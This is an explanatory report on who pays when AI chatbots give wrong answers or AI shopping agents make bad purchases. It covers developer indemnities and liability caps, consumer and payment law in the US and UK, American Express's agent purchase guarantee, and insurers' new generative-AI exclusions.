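These indemnities do not cover factual errors. If Air Canada had built its chatbot on Claude or one of OpenAI's models under these terms, Moffatt's complaint would not have triggered either indemnity, because nobody alleged an intellectual property violation. The Google Cloud indemnity described earlier has the same limit. In the table for the hotel example, the row in which the developer bears the whole $600 therefore applies only if the agency has negotiated a special promise covering factual errors.

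The airline could try suing the developer for breach of contract, but neither company guarantees that its output is accurate. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised only that its services would broadly match their documentation. Both companies also cap ordinary liability to business customers at 12 months' fees, though they exempt their intellectual property indemnities from the cap. A customer whose chatbot misleads thousands of people can therefore recover no more than those fees, even though it may have uncapped protection against a large copyright judgment.

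That version of OpenAI's agreement required customers to indemnify OpenAI against outside claims related to the applications they built on its models, including claims over wrong answers. If a misled passenger had sued OpenAI, the airline would have had to pay for OpenAI's defence. OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with one that ConductAtlas dates to 1 January 2026, which still limits recovery to 12 months' fees. Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about their inputs and about prohibited uses of Claude. OpenAI also requires an indemnity from merchants that supply it with product listings, and caps its own liability to them at $1,000. Colorado bans certain indemnities, but in most places the parties can allocate these losses largely as they like.

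A passenger who uses an airline's chatbot normally hasn't accepted the developer's consumer terms, so the developer's $100 cap does not bind her. The developer's business terms can still affect her claim. Anthropic's, for example, require its customers to warn their users that factual statements may be false and need checking. An airline could cite that warning as evidence that she should not have relied on the answer, though the reasoning in *Moffatt* would make that argument harder.

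### Accuracy guarantees in tax software

Makers of tax software do guarantee accuracy, within limits. In recent tax years, Intuit has promised to pay any federal or state penalty and interest that a user incurs because of a TurboTax calculation error. The user has to send Intuit the tax authority's notice, proof of payment and a copy of the return. H&R Block has made a similar promise for its software, up to $10,000.

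These guarantees generally exclude the tax itself. Suppose a calculation error makes a customer underpay her tax by $3,000, and the tax authority charges her a $600 penalty and $150 in interest. Intuit would pay her $750, but she would still owe the $3,000, which is fair because she would have owed it without the error.

The guarantee is much less useful if the error makes her overpay, because her loss is then the extra tax itself. She may be able to recover it by amending her return, if she notices in time. Intuit has a separate guarantee for users who get a larger refund by another method, but it returns only the price of the software. H&R Block goes further with an optional plan called Peace of Mind, which reimburses up to $6,000 of additional tax when the company makes an error on a return its staff prepared.

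A guarantee of calculations does not clearly cover advice from an AI assistant in the same program. If the assistant wrongly tells a user that she can deduct her commuting costs, and she enters them, her return will be wrong even though the software's arithmetic is right. To claim under the guarantee, she would have to argue that bad advice is a kind of calculation error, and Intuit would have a good argument that it isn't.

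The same distinction helps explain why chatbot developers offer nothing comparable. A tax authority's notice usually identifies the mistake and the exact penalty, so Intuit can check a claim with little work. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to investigate what the user asked, whether the answer was wrong, and what she would otherwise have done. But this excuse is weaker for a company that sells a chatbot for one narrow task. A travel agency could easily promise to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers about cancellation, since it can check the answer against the booking.

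### When consumer law overrides the terms

The companies acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all choose California law for American consumers, and a California court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. The court considers how the parties made the contract, including whether the consumer could negotiate, and how one-sided the result is. Users cannot negotiate ChatGPT's terms, so the argument would mostly be about how one-sided they are. A $100 cap looks harsher when a user is seriously injured than when a user loses $150 by relying on a free service.

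California also bars companies from using contracts to avoid liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury, as well as complete exclusions of liability. Few consumer AI mistakes are wilful, however. A developer that carelessly releases an unreliable chatbot has a much better chance of enforcing its cap than one that knowingly deceives its users.

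Consumers get more protection for personal injury, but the details depend on whether a court classifies the product as a good or a service. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, a term excluding consequential damages for injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. A developer would argue that a chatbot is a service. In 2025, OpenAI cited its terms, including the clause on relying on output, in response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

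British law restricts disclaimers more directly. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business that sells a service to a consumer must also use reasonable care and skill, and cannot contract out of that duty. It may cap its liability for breaching the duty, but not below the price the consumer paid, and any higher cap must be fair. In the European Union, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance against her. This protection is separate from the product liability rules discussed earlier, and it can apply to purely financial losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate consumer terms for Europe.

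Even if a court strikes out a $100 cap on damages, the consumer still has to prove that the developer is liable. The warnings may count against her, as they did against Liang in Hangzhou, and the court can conclude that a user who had read them should have checked the answer.

### What is an indemnity worth?

An indemnity is also worth only what the company behind it can pay. Suppose a start-up agrees to cover 400 travel agencies for its chatbot's mistakes. After a faulty update, the chatbot misstates the cancellation rules, and each agency owes its customers $20,000. The start-up then owes the agencies $8 million. If it has $2 million and no insurance, and the money is split equally, each agency gets $5,000 and bears the other $15,000 itself. Travellers still get their money if their agency can pay, but a small agency might fail too.

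An agency can reduce this risk by asking for a guarantee from a richer parent company, or for proof of insurance that covers the promise. It should also check which company is making the promise. Business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, for example, contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, not with its American parent. Unless the parent guarantees the promise, those customers would ordinarily have to seek payment from the Irish company.

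## Who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing?

A travel agency makes the mistake itself when its chatbot misstates a refund rule. But when an AI agent books the wrong hotel for its user, the hotel has usually done nothing wrong, because it received a valid order and a valid payment. The user has to try to recover her money from her bank or card issuer, from the company behind the agent, or through a guarantee that comes with her card.

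Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study*, an article about American Express, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a "quiet hotel room under $250". The agent books one beside a busy street. Suppose the user needs the room for one night, the agent books it without showing it to her first, and the rate is non-refundable. She sees the confirmation the next morning and asks the hotel to cancel, but it refuses. Her chances of getting the money back depend heavily on how the agent paid.

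### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically, including by debit card. The detailed rules are in Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if it passes three tests:

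- Somebody other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer received no benefit from it.

A consumer loses little to an unauthorised transfer if she reports it quickly. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association for retail banks, lists the limits on her loss. She loses at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days. After that, she can lose any amount that the bank could have saved if she had reported the transfer in time. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

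She loses all this protection if she gave the other person her "access device" (a card, code or other way into the account). The transfer then does not count as unauthorised, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the consumer is fully liable even when the person she authorised, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority she gave. If a man lends his brother a debit card for $40 of groceries and the brother buys a $400 television, the bank does not have to refund the man.

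An agent with the woman's debit card number seems to be in much the same position as the brother. If it books a room at $310, she pays the full $310, not $50. She can tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, but this only helps with later purchases.

Transfers still count as unauthorised if somebody got hold of the card through fraud or robbery, so a consumer whose fake shopping agent steals her card details is better protected than one whose genuine agent makes a mistake. The bankers' paper wrongly states that the access-device exception does not apply if the consumer received a benefit. Under the regulation's definition, a benefit counts against her.

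### Credit cards

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit the consumer's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and she owes nothing if a stranger used only her card number, as in most online fraud. But the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use more narrowly than Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

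State law determines whether each kind of authority exists. In general, actual authority is the permission the cardholder gave, in this case to book a quiet room under $250. Implied authority covers whatever that permission reasonably includes, such as paying the hotel tax. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led the seller to believe. If she gave the agent a working card and the hotel couldn't have known about the $250 limit, the agent probably had apparent authority to spend $310.

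The official commentary reaches the same result more directly. A cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable when that person exceeds the permission, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. A cardholder who benefits from the arrangement, even slightly, can also lose a claim of unauthorised use. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court held that he could not claim unauthorised use because he had benefited from the arrangement.

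Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute a charge, regardless of who authorised it, if they did not accept the goods or services or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The issuer must normally receive the cardholder's written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, although the card networks' own rules may.

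This right is aimed at sellers' failures. The hotel did not deliver what it agreed to if its listing promised a quiet courtyard room and the woman got one above a nightclub. But if the listing described a lively street and the agent booked it anyway, the hotel delivered what the agent ordered. She could still argue that she never accepted the room, and her case is stronger if she rejected it immediately than if she slept there and complained afterwards. The regulation refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designee", so the hotel could reply that her agent accepted the room for her.

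Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing from June 2026, predicts that consumers will use this right beyond its purpose. Someone who merely dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to call it a delivery failure. The issuer may credit her account, but in practice it recovers the money from the seller through a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. A small hotel could pay for a mistake by software it did not choose, and its payment processor may penalise or drop it if it gets too many chargebacks.

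### Do these rules settle the matter for software?

Lawyers disagree about whether rules written for people who share their bank credentials with a brother or co-worker also apply to people who share them with software. Goodwin considers disputes between consumers and their banks "largely settled". In its view, a user who gives her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", bears the consequences unless she had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

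The Consumer Bankers Association considers the position "unclear, at best". Its paper, from an autumn 2025 symposium with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, leaves open whether giving an agent access to an account counts as handing over an access device. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that banks may end up "underwriting" agents' errors. In Lande's example, an agent uses a consumer's debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The consumer might argue that the agent's supplier tricked her into handing over the card by implying that the agent would never buy 260 of anything.

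The banks' lobbyists had not settled on Goodwin's view by the summer either. *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) records a June exchange in which Foster asked what happens when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, replied that people were only beginning to investigate such questions, and that Congress and regulators should consider them carefully.

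Goodwin seems to be right about the most common arrangement, in which the consumer types her card number into an agent or gives it her password. It would not help her much to argue that software cannot be the "person" who received the access device under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is merely her tool, she initiated the transfer herself, and if the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card.

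A fraud claim is also weak in ordinary cases, because misreading an instruction is not deception and the supplier has probably warned the consumer that its agent can make mistakes. Her case would be stronger if the supplier had knowingly lied about what the agent could do.

It is less clear who pays when the agent never receives the card number. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives the seller a payment token, a substitute number supplied by the card network. The consumer could argue that she never handed over an access device, so the bank must show that the agent had actual authority. On a debit card, an agent that ignored her $250 limit arguably lacked that authority. She would still have to show that she received no benefit, which is easier if she never used the room. Her argument is weaker on a credit card, where apparent authority is enough.

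Some banks are avoiding the question of who pays by blocking agents. On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase executives said that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something unwanted, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A month later the bank was also blocking agents that shop with a customer's card number, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026)).

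### Suing the agent's supplier

If the bank does not have to pay, the woman can still blame the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin considers this dispute much harder to predict than the one with the bank, because no payment statute covers it. The outcome would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist.

It is relatively easy to judge whether an agent has exceeded a price limit. Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that satisfies every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never specified a longer connection, but any competent human travel agent would have known she needed one. The supplier could prevent such disputes by having the agent ask her to approve every term before it buys, but then the agent would save her little effort.

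A human travel agent would also owe her legal duties of care and loyalty. Some participants in the bankers' symposium debated whether an AI agent is legally an agent, since the usual American definition refers to a person who consents to act for somebody else. If the supplier owes no such duties, it might be free to favour hotels that pay it commission, although hiding this from users could still be illegal deception. Even a user with a strong claim may recover little, because AI companies' terms cap their liability.

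The symposium's participants mostly preferred private rules to new legislation. They suggested that card networks could require agents to meet common standards, much as the networks already do for payment security. One participant proposed that states license AI suppliers and require surety bonds to cover consumers' losses. This would help consumers more directly than a technical standard because money would be set aside for them, but licensing is slow and expensive. For example, getting money transmission licences in 49 states can take two years and cost more than $1 million.

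Agents could also move purchases to payment methods that give consumers fewer rights. Card networks charge sellers fees that help pay for refunds and fraud protection. An agent looking for the lowest price might save its user a few dollars by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The user may discover only after a bad purchase that she has given up the right to dispute it.

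### Can she undo the booking?

The woman might also try to cancel the contract with the hotel, but the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) makes that harder. Nearly every American state, though not New York, has adopted this 1999 model law. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program that initiates or responds to an action without an individual's review, so the definition covers both an AI agent and a hotel's ordinary booking system. The hotel can therefore insist that the booking is valid even though the woman was asleep when her agent made it.

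Section 10 does let people undo certain errors. Suppose she uses the hotel's own website and accidentally types 11 nights instead of one, and the site takes her money without showing a confirmation page. She can avoid the booking if four things are true:

1. She made the error herself while dealing with the hotel's automated system.
2. The system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
3. When she learned of the error, she promptly told the hotel that she had not meant to be bound, and followed its reasonable instructions for returning anything she had received.
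4. She has not used the room or gained any other value from it.

The hotel cannot contract out of this rule, but it can easily avoid it by showing customers a confirmation page, as most booking sites do.

Section 10 does not fit a mistake by the woman's own agent well, because it covers an error by an individual who is dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Here her agent made the error, and she did not deal with the hotel's system. She could argue that the AI agent really belongs to its supplier and that she made an error in instructing it. But the hotel would then say that its confirmation page gave her side a chance to correct the booking and her agent clicked through.

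Another part of section 10 applies if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. This could become useful if hotels and agents agree to check each order against the customer's recorded instructions. If the agent sends the $250 limit with the order and the hotel skips the agreed check, the woman would have a reasonable argument that she can avoid the $310 booking, provided the mismatch counts as an error in transmission.

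Otherwise she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually gives little help to a person who made the mistake alone. Her best chance is to show that the seller had reason to know about the mistake. A restaurant might well suspect an error in an online order for 260 nuggets for one person, but a hotel would not suspect one in a booking for a $310 room.

### American Express's guarantee

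On 14 April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect cardholders against some of these mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* calls the scheme Agent Purchase Protection and lists its main conditions:

- The cardholder must have paid with a US credit card issued by American Express.
- American Express must have registered the agent, and the agent must use the company's software for agent payments.
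- The agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's "purchase intent", a record of what she wanted, which she has authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that record.
- She must first have tried to return the purchase to the seller, where this is possible.

If the claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. This is first-party cover, so the cardholder does not have to show that the hotel broke its promise or that the agent's supplier was careless. She also keeps her ordinary right to dispute the charge.

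The main weakness is that American Express may refuse a claim where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The restriction is understandable, because otherwise any disappointed customer could claim a refund, but people often hand a task to an agent because it involves judgement. American Express can also change the terms at any time.

American Express is trying to reduce the problem by recording instructions more precisely. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, told Tearsheet that the company treats intent as a "structured, verifiable representation" of what the cardholder wants, rather than a loose instruction. In October it presented a framework for checking that intent before the agent pays (Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026)). Few travellers ask for a room "at least 200 metres from a main road", but that request would be much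 easier to enforce than one for a quiet room.

In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, Kubinec (2026) asked Gebb about the cost. Gebb replied that agents would improve and that confident customers would spend more through American Express. The early cost was probably small because there were few transactions to cover. Gebb said there had been about as many press releases on agent shopping as transactions.

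### Is the guarantee in force?

The American Express scheme is probably not in effect yet. In its terms, the company describes what it will do "in the future" and promises to provide a list of registered agents and the full conditions later. Registration of the agent is one of the conditions for a claim, but American Express was still developing the specifications for registering agents when it announced the scheme.

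Its first live connection to an AI agent came in November, with ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), mentions a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item, but not a new guarantee against the agent's own errors. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that the service reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 4 December, again with each card's existing protections.

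Even if Agent Purchase Protection were in force, it would do little for someone using ChatGPT Wallet as it works now. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026)). This should catch most wrong bookings. But if the woman glances at a $310 total and approves it, she has authorised a $310 room, and her approval is evidence against her claim. American Express could reasonably treat the approved basket as her purchase intent and conclude that the agent did not deviate from it.

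The guarantee would therefore be most valuable for agents that buy without final approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so this gap could soon become important.

Other payment companies' protections don't clearly help a person whose agent had permission to buy but chose badly, if the product arrives exactly as the seller described. Visa and Mastercard, like American Express, have zero-liability policies, which waive the $50 that a consumer might owe under federal law after an unauthorised payment. Their chargeback rules also cover undelivered and counterfeit goods. PayPal's Purchase Protection covers eligible purchases that never arrive or differ significantly from the seller's description.

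According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that run shopping agents to register with it, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions, and keep records. An agent that follows these rules should refuse to book the $310 room. If it books the room anyway, the records may help the woman prove her case against the supplier, but the rules do not entitle her to a refund.

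### The hotel booking, with variations

The table covers the case where American Express's guarantee is in force on its published terms and the hotel has described its rooms accurately. As before, the woman did not approve the final booking, and she asked the hotel to cancel as soon as she saw it.

| What the agent did | Result under payment law | Result under the American Express guarantee |
|---|---|---|
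| Booked a quiet room at $310 on her Amex credit card | She probably pays | American Express should pay the $310 |
| Booked a noisy room at $240 on her Amex credit card | She probably pays | American Express may refuse |
| Booked the $310 room, but the agent was unregistered | She probably pays | No cover |
| Booked the $310 room on her debit card | She almost certainly pays if she gave the agent her card number | No cover |

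The $310 room is the simplest claim because anyone can compare the price with the woman's $250 limit. She should get the whole price back, not just the $60 above her limit, since the terms cover the full transaction amount. It is less clear what happens if she stays in the room anyway, since a full refund would be generous for a room she had used.

Even a price limit can be disputed. If the agent books a room advertised at $235 and the hotel adds 15% in taxes, the total is $270.25. That exceeds her limit if the recorded intent was a total under $250, but not if it was a room rate under $250. A well-designed agent would ask her which she meant before sending the record to American Express.

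Tearsheet explains the guarantee with the example of a noisy hotel room, which is among the hardest cases to claim for. "Quiet" is a little less subjective than "really nice", because one can measure noise or count complaints in reviews. But unless the agent recorded such a measure beforehand, American Express would have to decide afterwards how much traffic noise is too much. If the hotel had wrongly advertised the room as quiet, the customer would do better to dispute the charge under Regulation Z than to claim on the guarantee.

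If the woman uses an unregistered agent, she has the same legal rights but no guarantee. She may not know this, because a registered and an unregistered agent could look identical to her and make the same mistake. American Express has promised to publish a list of registered agents, which should help careful customers, but a warning in the app before she pays would be more useful.

She is worst off with a debit card. The guarantee does not apply, she has no federal right to dispute a charge for a service she did not accept, and the money is out of her account while she seeks a refund. She can still ask the hotel for a voluntary refund, seek a chargeback if the card network's rules allow one, or bring a claim against the agent's supplier. Anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised would be wise to give it a credit card.

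### The same booking in Britain

The UK Treasury has raised agentic payments in a consultation. British law already treats cards and bank transfers differently from American law, and in one respect more generously. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If somebody uses her lost or stolen card, she normally loses at most £35, and the bank must refund the rest. But she can lose the full amount if she deliberately or very carelessly failed to protect her login details, and a bank might argue that she did so by giving her password to an agent.

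If a traveller pays by credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card issuer share the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. If a hotel advertises a £240 room as quiet and it overlooks a nightclub, the guest can claim from the issuer without suing the hotel first. If the advertisement was accurate and her agent ignored it, the hotel is not liable, so she has no section 75 claim against the issuer.

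## Which insurance policies cover AI mistakes?

A consumer who cannot get her money back through her bank or card issuer has to claim against the business behind the chatbot or agent. That business may hold several liability policies, whose wording often predates generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The table shows how the four most relevant kinds of policy would usually treat the $600 hotel example, in which a travel agency's chatbot wrongly told a customer she could cancel for free.

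| Policy | What usually triggers payment | Would it cover the $600? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or wrongs such as libel | No |
| Errors and omissions | A claim that the policyholder made a mistake in its services | Possibly |
| Cyber | A security failure or data breach | Usually not |
| Media liability | Libel, copyright infringement and similar claims over published content | Rarely |

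### Where a wrong answer fits

General liability insurance can cover claims from people hurt by an AI's wrong answer, but not claims for a lost refund. If a hotel's chatbot tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dessert is safe and she ends up in hospital, the hotel's policy would ordinarily cover her claim. It would normally also cover a libel claim from a guest whom the chatbot falsely accused of theft.

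Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is the most promising policy for the $600, because it can cover purely financial losses. But Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, says that technology E&O protects companies that provide technology services, not the businesses that use their tools. The software company that built the chatbot probably has this cover. The travel agency needs a different version of E&O, called professional liability, which a shop or an airline may never have bought.

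Even when a business has the right policy, its insurer may dispute whether the policy covers a chatbot's error. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarise a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. According to the report, an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to notice an AI system's error, but not a fault in the policyholder's own software. If a solicitor files an AI-written brief without checking it, any mistake in it is one a person failed to notice. A wrong answer from a travel agency's chatbot looks more like a software fault, since no employee reads the answer before the customer does.

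Some insurers take a more generous view. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for risk managers, says a model's incorrect advice may still be an E&O loss. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, considers technology E&O more relevant than cyber insurance but warns that cover is not guaranteed, partly because the policy wording predates software that can give different answers to the same question.

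Two common terms can also reduce an E&O payment. Many policies exclude refunds of the policyholder's own fees. This exclusion should not affect the travel agency, because the hotel kept the $600, but an insurer could argue that the damages in *Moffatt* were a partial refund of the airline's own fare. The other term is a sublimit, a lower cap on one type of loss. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times that a policy covering up to $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities (*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, 2025, reprinted by Armilla). If 1,000 customers each lost $600, a $25,000 sublimit would cover about 4% of the $600,000 total.

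Cyber insurance usually does not cover wrong answers because, as Ropes & Gray explain, an invented fact is an operational error, not a security incident. A chatbot could trigger the policy if it showed one customer another's passport details. But some insurers have widened this cover. Buchalter's *AI Insurance Coverage* (2026) mentions an addition to AXA's cyber policy for generative AI risks, including "machine learning wrongful acts", but warns that such additions can narrow cover while appearing to extend it.

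Media liability insurance covers publishers, advertisers and other businesses for what they publish. It could help a company whose chatbot copied a guidebook or defamed a restaurant. It is much less useful when a chatbot misquotes a price or refund rule, since these policies commonly exclude inaccurate descriptions of the policyholder's own prices.

The customer's choice of legal claim can also determine which policy applies, or whether any does. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, notes that cover generally depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. If the hotel customer sues for negligent misrepresentation, the agency's E&O insurer may have to defend it. If she sues only for breach of a promise to allow free cancellation, the insurer may invoke an exclusion for contractual liability. So a consumer who wants the insurer involved has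 a reason to include a negligence-based claim, even if the contract claim is easier to prove.

### The end of silent cover

When an older policy does not mention AI, any cover it provides for AI losses is called silent cover. The hotel guest with the nut allergy benefits from it because her claim is for bodily injury and the hotel's general liability policy does not exclude chatbots. Insurers dislike silent cover because they never charged for the risk.

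Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, Maersk, Merck, Mondelez and other companies without cyber policies tried to claim on their property insurance, according to Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026). Insurers resisted the claims, then added cyber exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees this pattern repeating faster with AI.

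In the United States the main change came from Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most general liability insurers build on. In January 2026, three optional exclusions for generative AI became available:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel and some copyright claims.
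- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so the hotel would still have cover for the guest's allergic reaction.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The definition plainly includes ChatGPT and any chatbot built on a similar model. It probably does not include a chatbot that follows a fixed script, because nobody trained it on data. Two hotels' chatbots could therefore give the same dangerous answer about a dessert, and only the hotel with the scripted chatbot would be insured.

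PropertyCasualty360 says the exclusion forms clarify that the standard policy was never written with this risk in mind, but also that attaching one will generally reduce the cover. A business with an older policy could argue from this reduction that the old wording covered AI, since otherwise no new exclusion would have been needed. The insurer would reply that the exclusion only removed doubt.

The Verisk forms make little difference to someone who has lost a refund, because general liability insurance did not cover that loss anyway. Exclusions in E&O policies matter more to her. W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, introduced one in 2025 for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability policies. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the exclusion applies to any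 actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity".

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the Berkley exclusion also covers failure to spot AI-generated content from others and any breach of a legal duty relating to AI. If the travel agency's E&O policy contained this exclusion, the insurer could refuse the $600 claim over the chatbot. It might also refuse a claim over an employee who relied on a hotel's AI-written description of its rooms, even if the agency itself used no AI.

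An exclusion added at renewal can also affect mistakes that the business has already made. General liability policies usually work on an occurrence basis, so the policy in force when the injury happened applies, no matter when the victim claims. E&O policies are typically claims-made, the lawyer David Halbreich explains in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*). Under a claims-made policy, the policy in force when the customer claims applies, and it may exclude mistakes made before a retroactive date.

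For example, the agency's chatbot gives its wrong answer in November, the agency renews its E&O policy in January with an AI exclusion, and the customer first complains in February. The agency has no cover for the claim, even though it had cover when the chatbot made the mistake. If the customer had complained in December and the agency had told its insurer promptly, the earlier policy would have applied.

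### What does "arising out of" mean?

The Verisk forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI but don't specify how much the AI must have contributed to the injury. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the broker Gallagher, warns that the broadest form may apply when AI is only one of several factors. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, who thinks the exclusion could apply to a contractor who used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job.

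Lawyers who act for policyholders read the words more narrowly. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, argues that courts interpret exclusions in the policyholder's favour and have refused to let such phrases automatically bar any claim remotely connected to the excluded conduct. It says courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, where the complaint includes allegations that do not clearly fall within the exclusion, or where the claim mixes excluded and covered matters.

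In the nut allergy case, if the kitchen printed the wrong ingredients on the menu and the chatbot merely repeated them, the hotel has a good argument that the guest's injury arose from the kitchen's mistake, because she would have had the same reaction if she had read the menu herself. If the menu was right and the chatbot invented its answer, the exclusion almost certainly applies. If a waiter also told her the dessert was safe, her claim is mixed, and the insurer may at least have to pay for the hotel's defence.

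Policyholders cannot count on winning such arguments. In *Practice Fusion v. Freedom Specialty Insurance Company*, a California appeal court denied a company more than $118 million of directors' and officers' cover because of a broad exclusion for professional services, Policyholder Pulse also reports. That case was not about AI. As of July 2026, no leading case had interpreted the AI exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal.

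Some insurers have tried to avoid the dispute with broader wording. Haynes Boone, another law firm, quotes an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. A court would find it harder to read those words narrowly. With the kitchen's incorrect menu, for example, the insurer would only have to show that the claim involved the chatbot. But this exclusion applies only to AI that the policyholder used, whereas Berkley's applies to AI used by anyone.

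### How many insurers use these exclusions?

Nobody has published a reliable count of policies that contain an AI exclusion. The available figures mostly count filings, because American insurers generally have to submit their standard wording to state regulators before using it.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the largest count, which Trades Coverage compiled. By 31 July 2026, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records, so the total does not mean that thousands of insurers have acted. It also does not show how many customers have the exclusion, so the article's title seems stronger than the evidence. The article names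 five large groups that had filed the Verisk forms or their own equivalents by April: Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank paper, cites a report in The Information that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites an approval rate of only about 41%, but with fewer than 1% rejected. The two figures come from different samples, and many of the filings in the second were probably still pending. In either case, regulators have put up little resistance, and the few rejections were for reasons such as overly broad wording or a missing definition of generative AI.

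Filing an exclusion does not commit an insurer to using it. The Big "I" says an insurer may keep a filed exclusion in reserve and apply it only to its riskiest customers. According to Ropes & Gray, several insurers have said publicly that they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells insurance to replace the AI coverage that the forms exclude.

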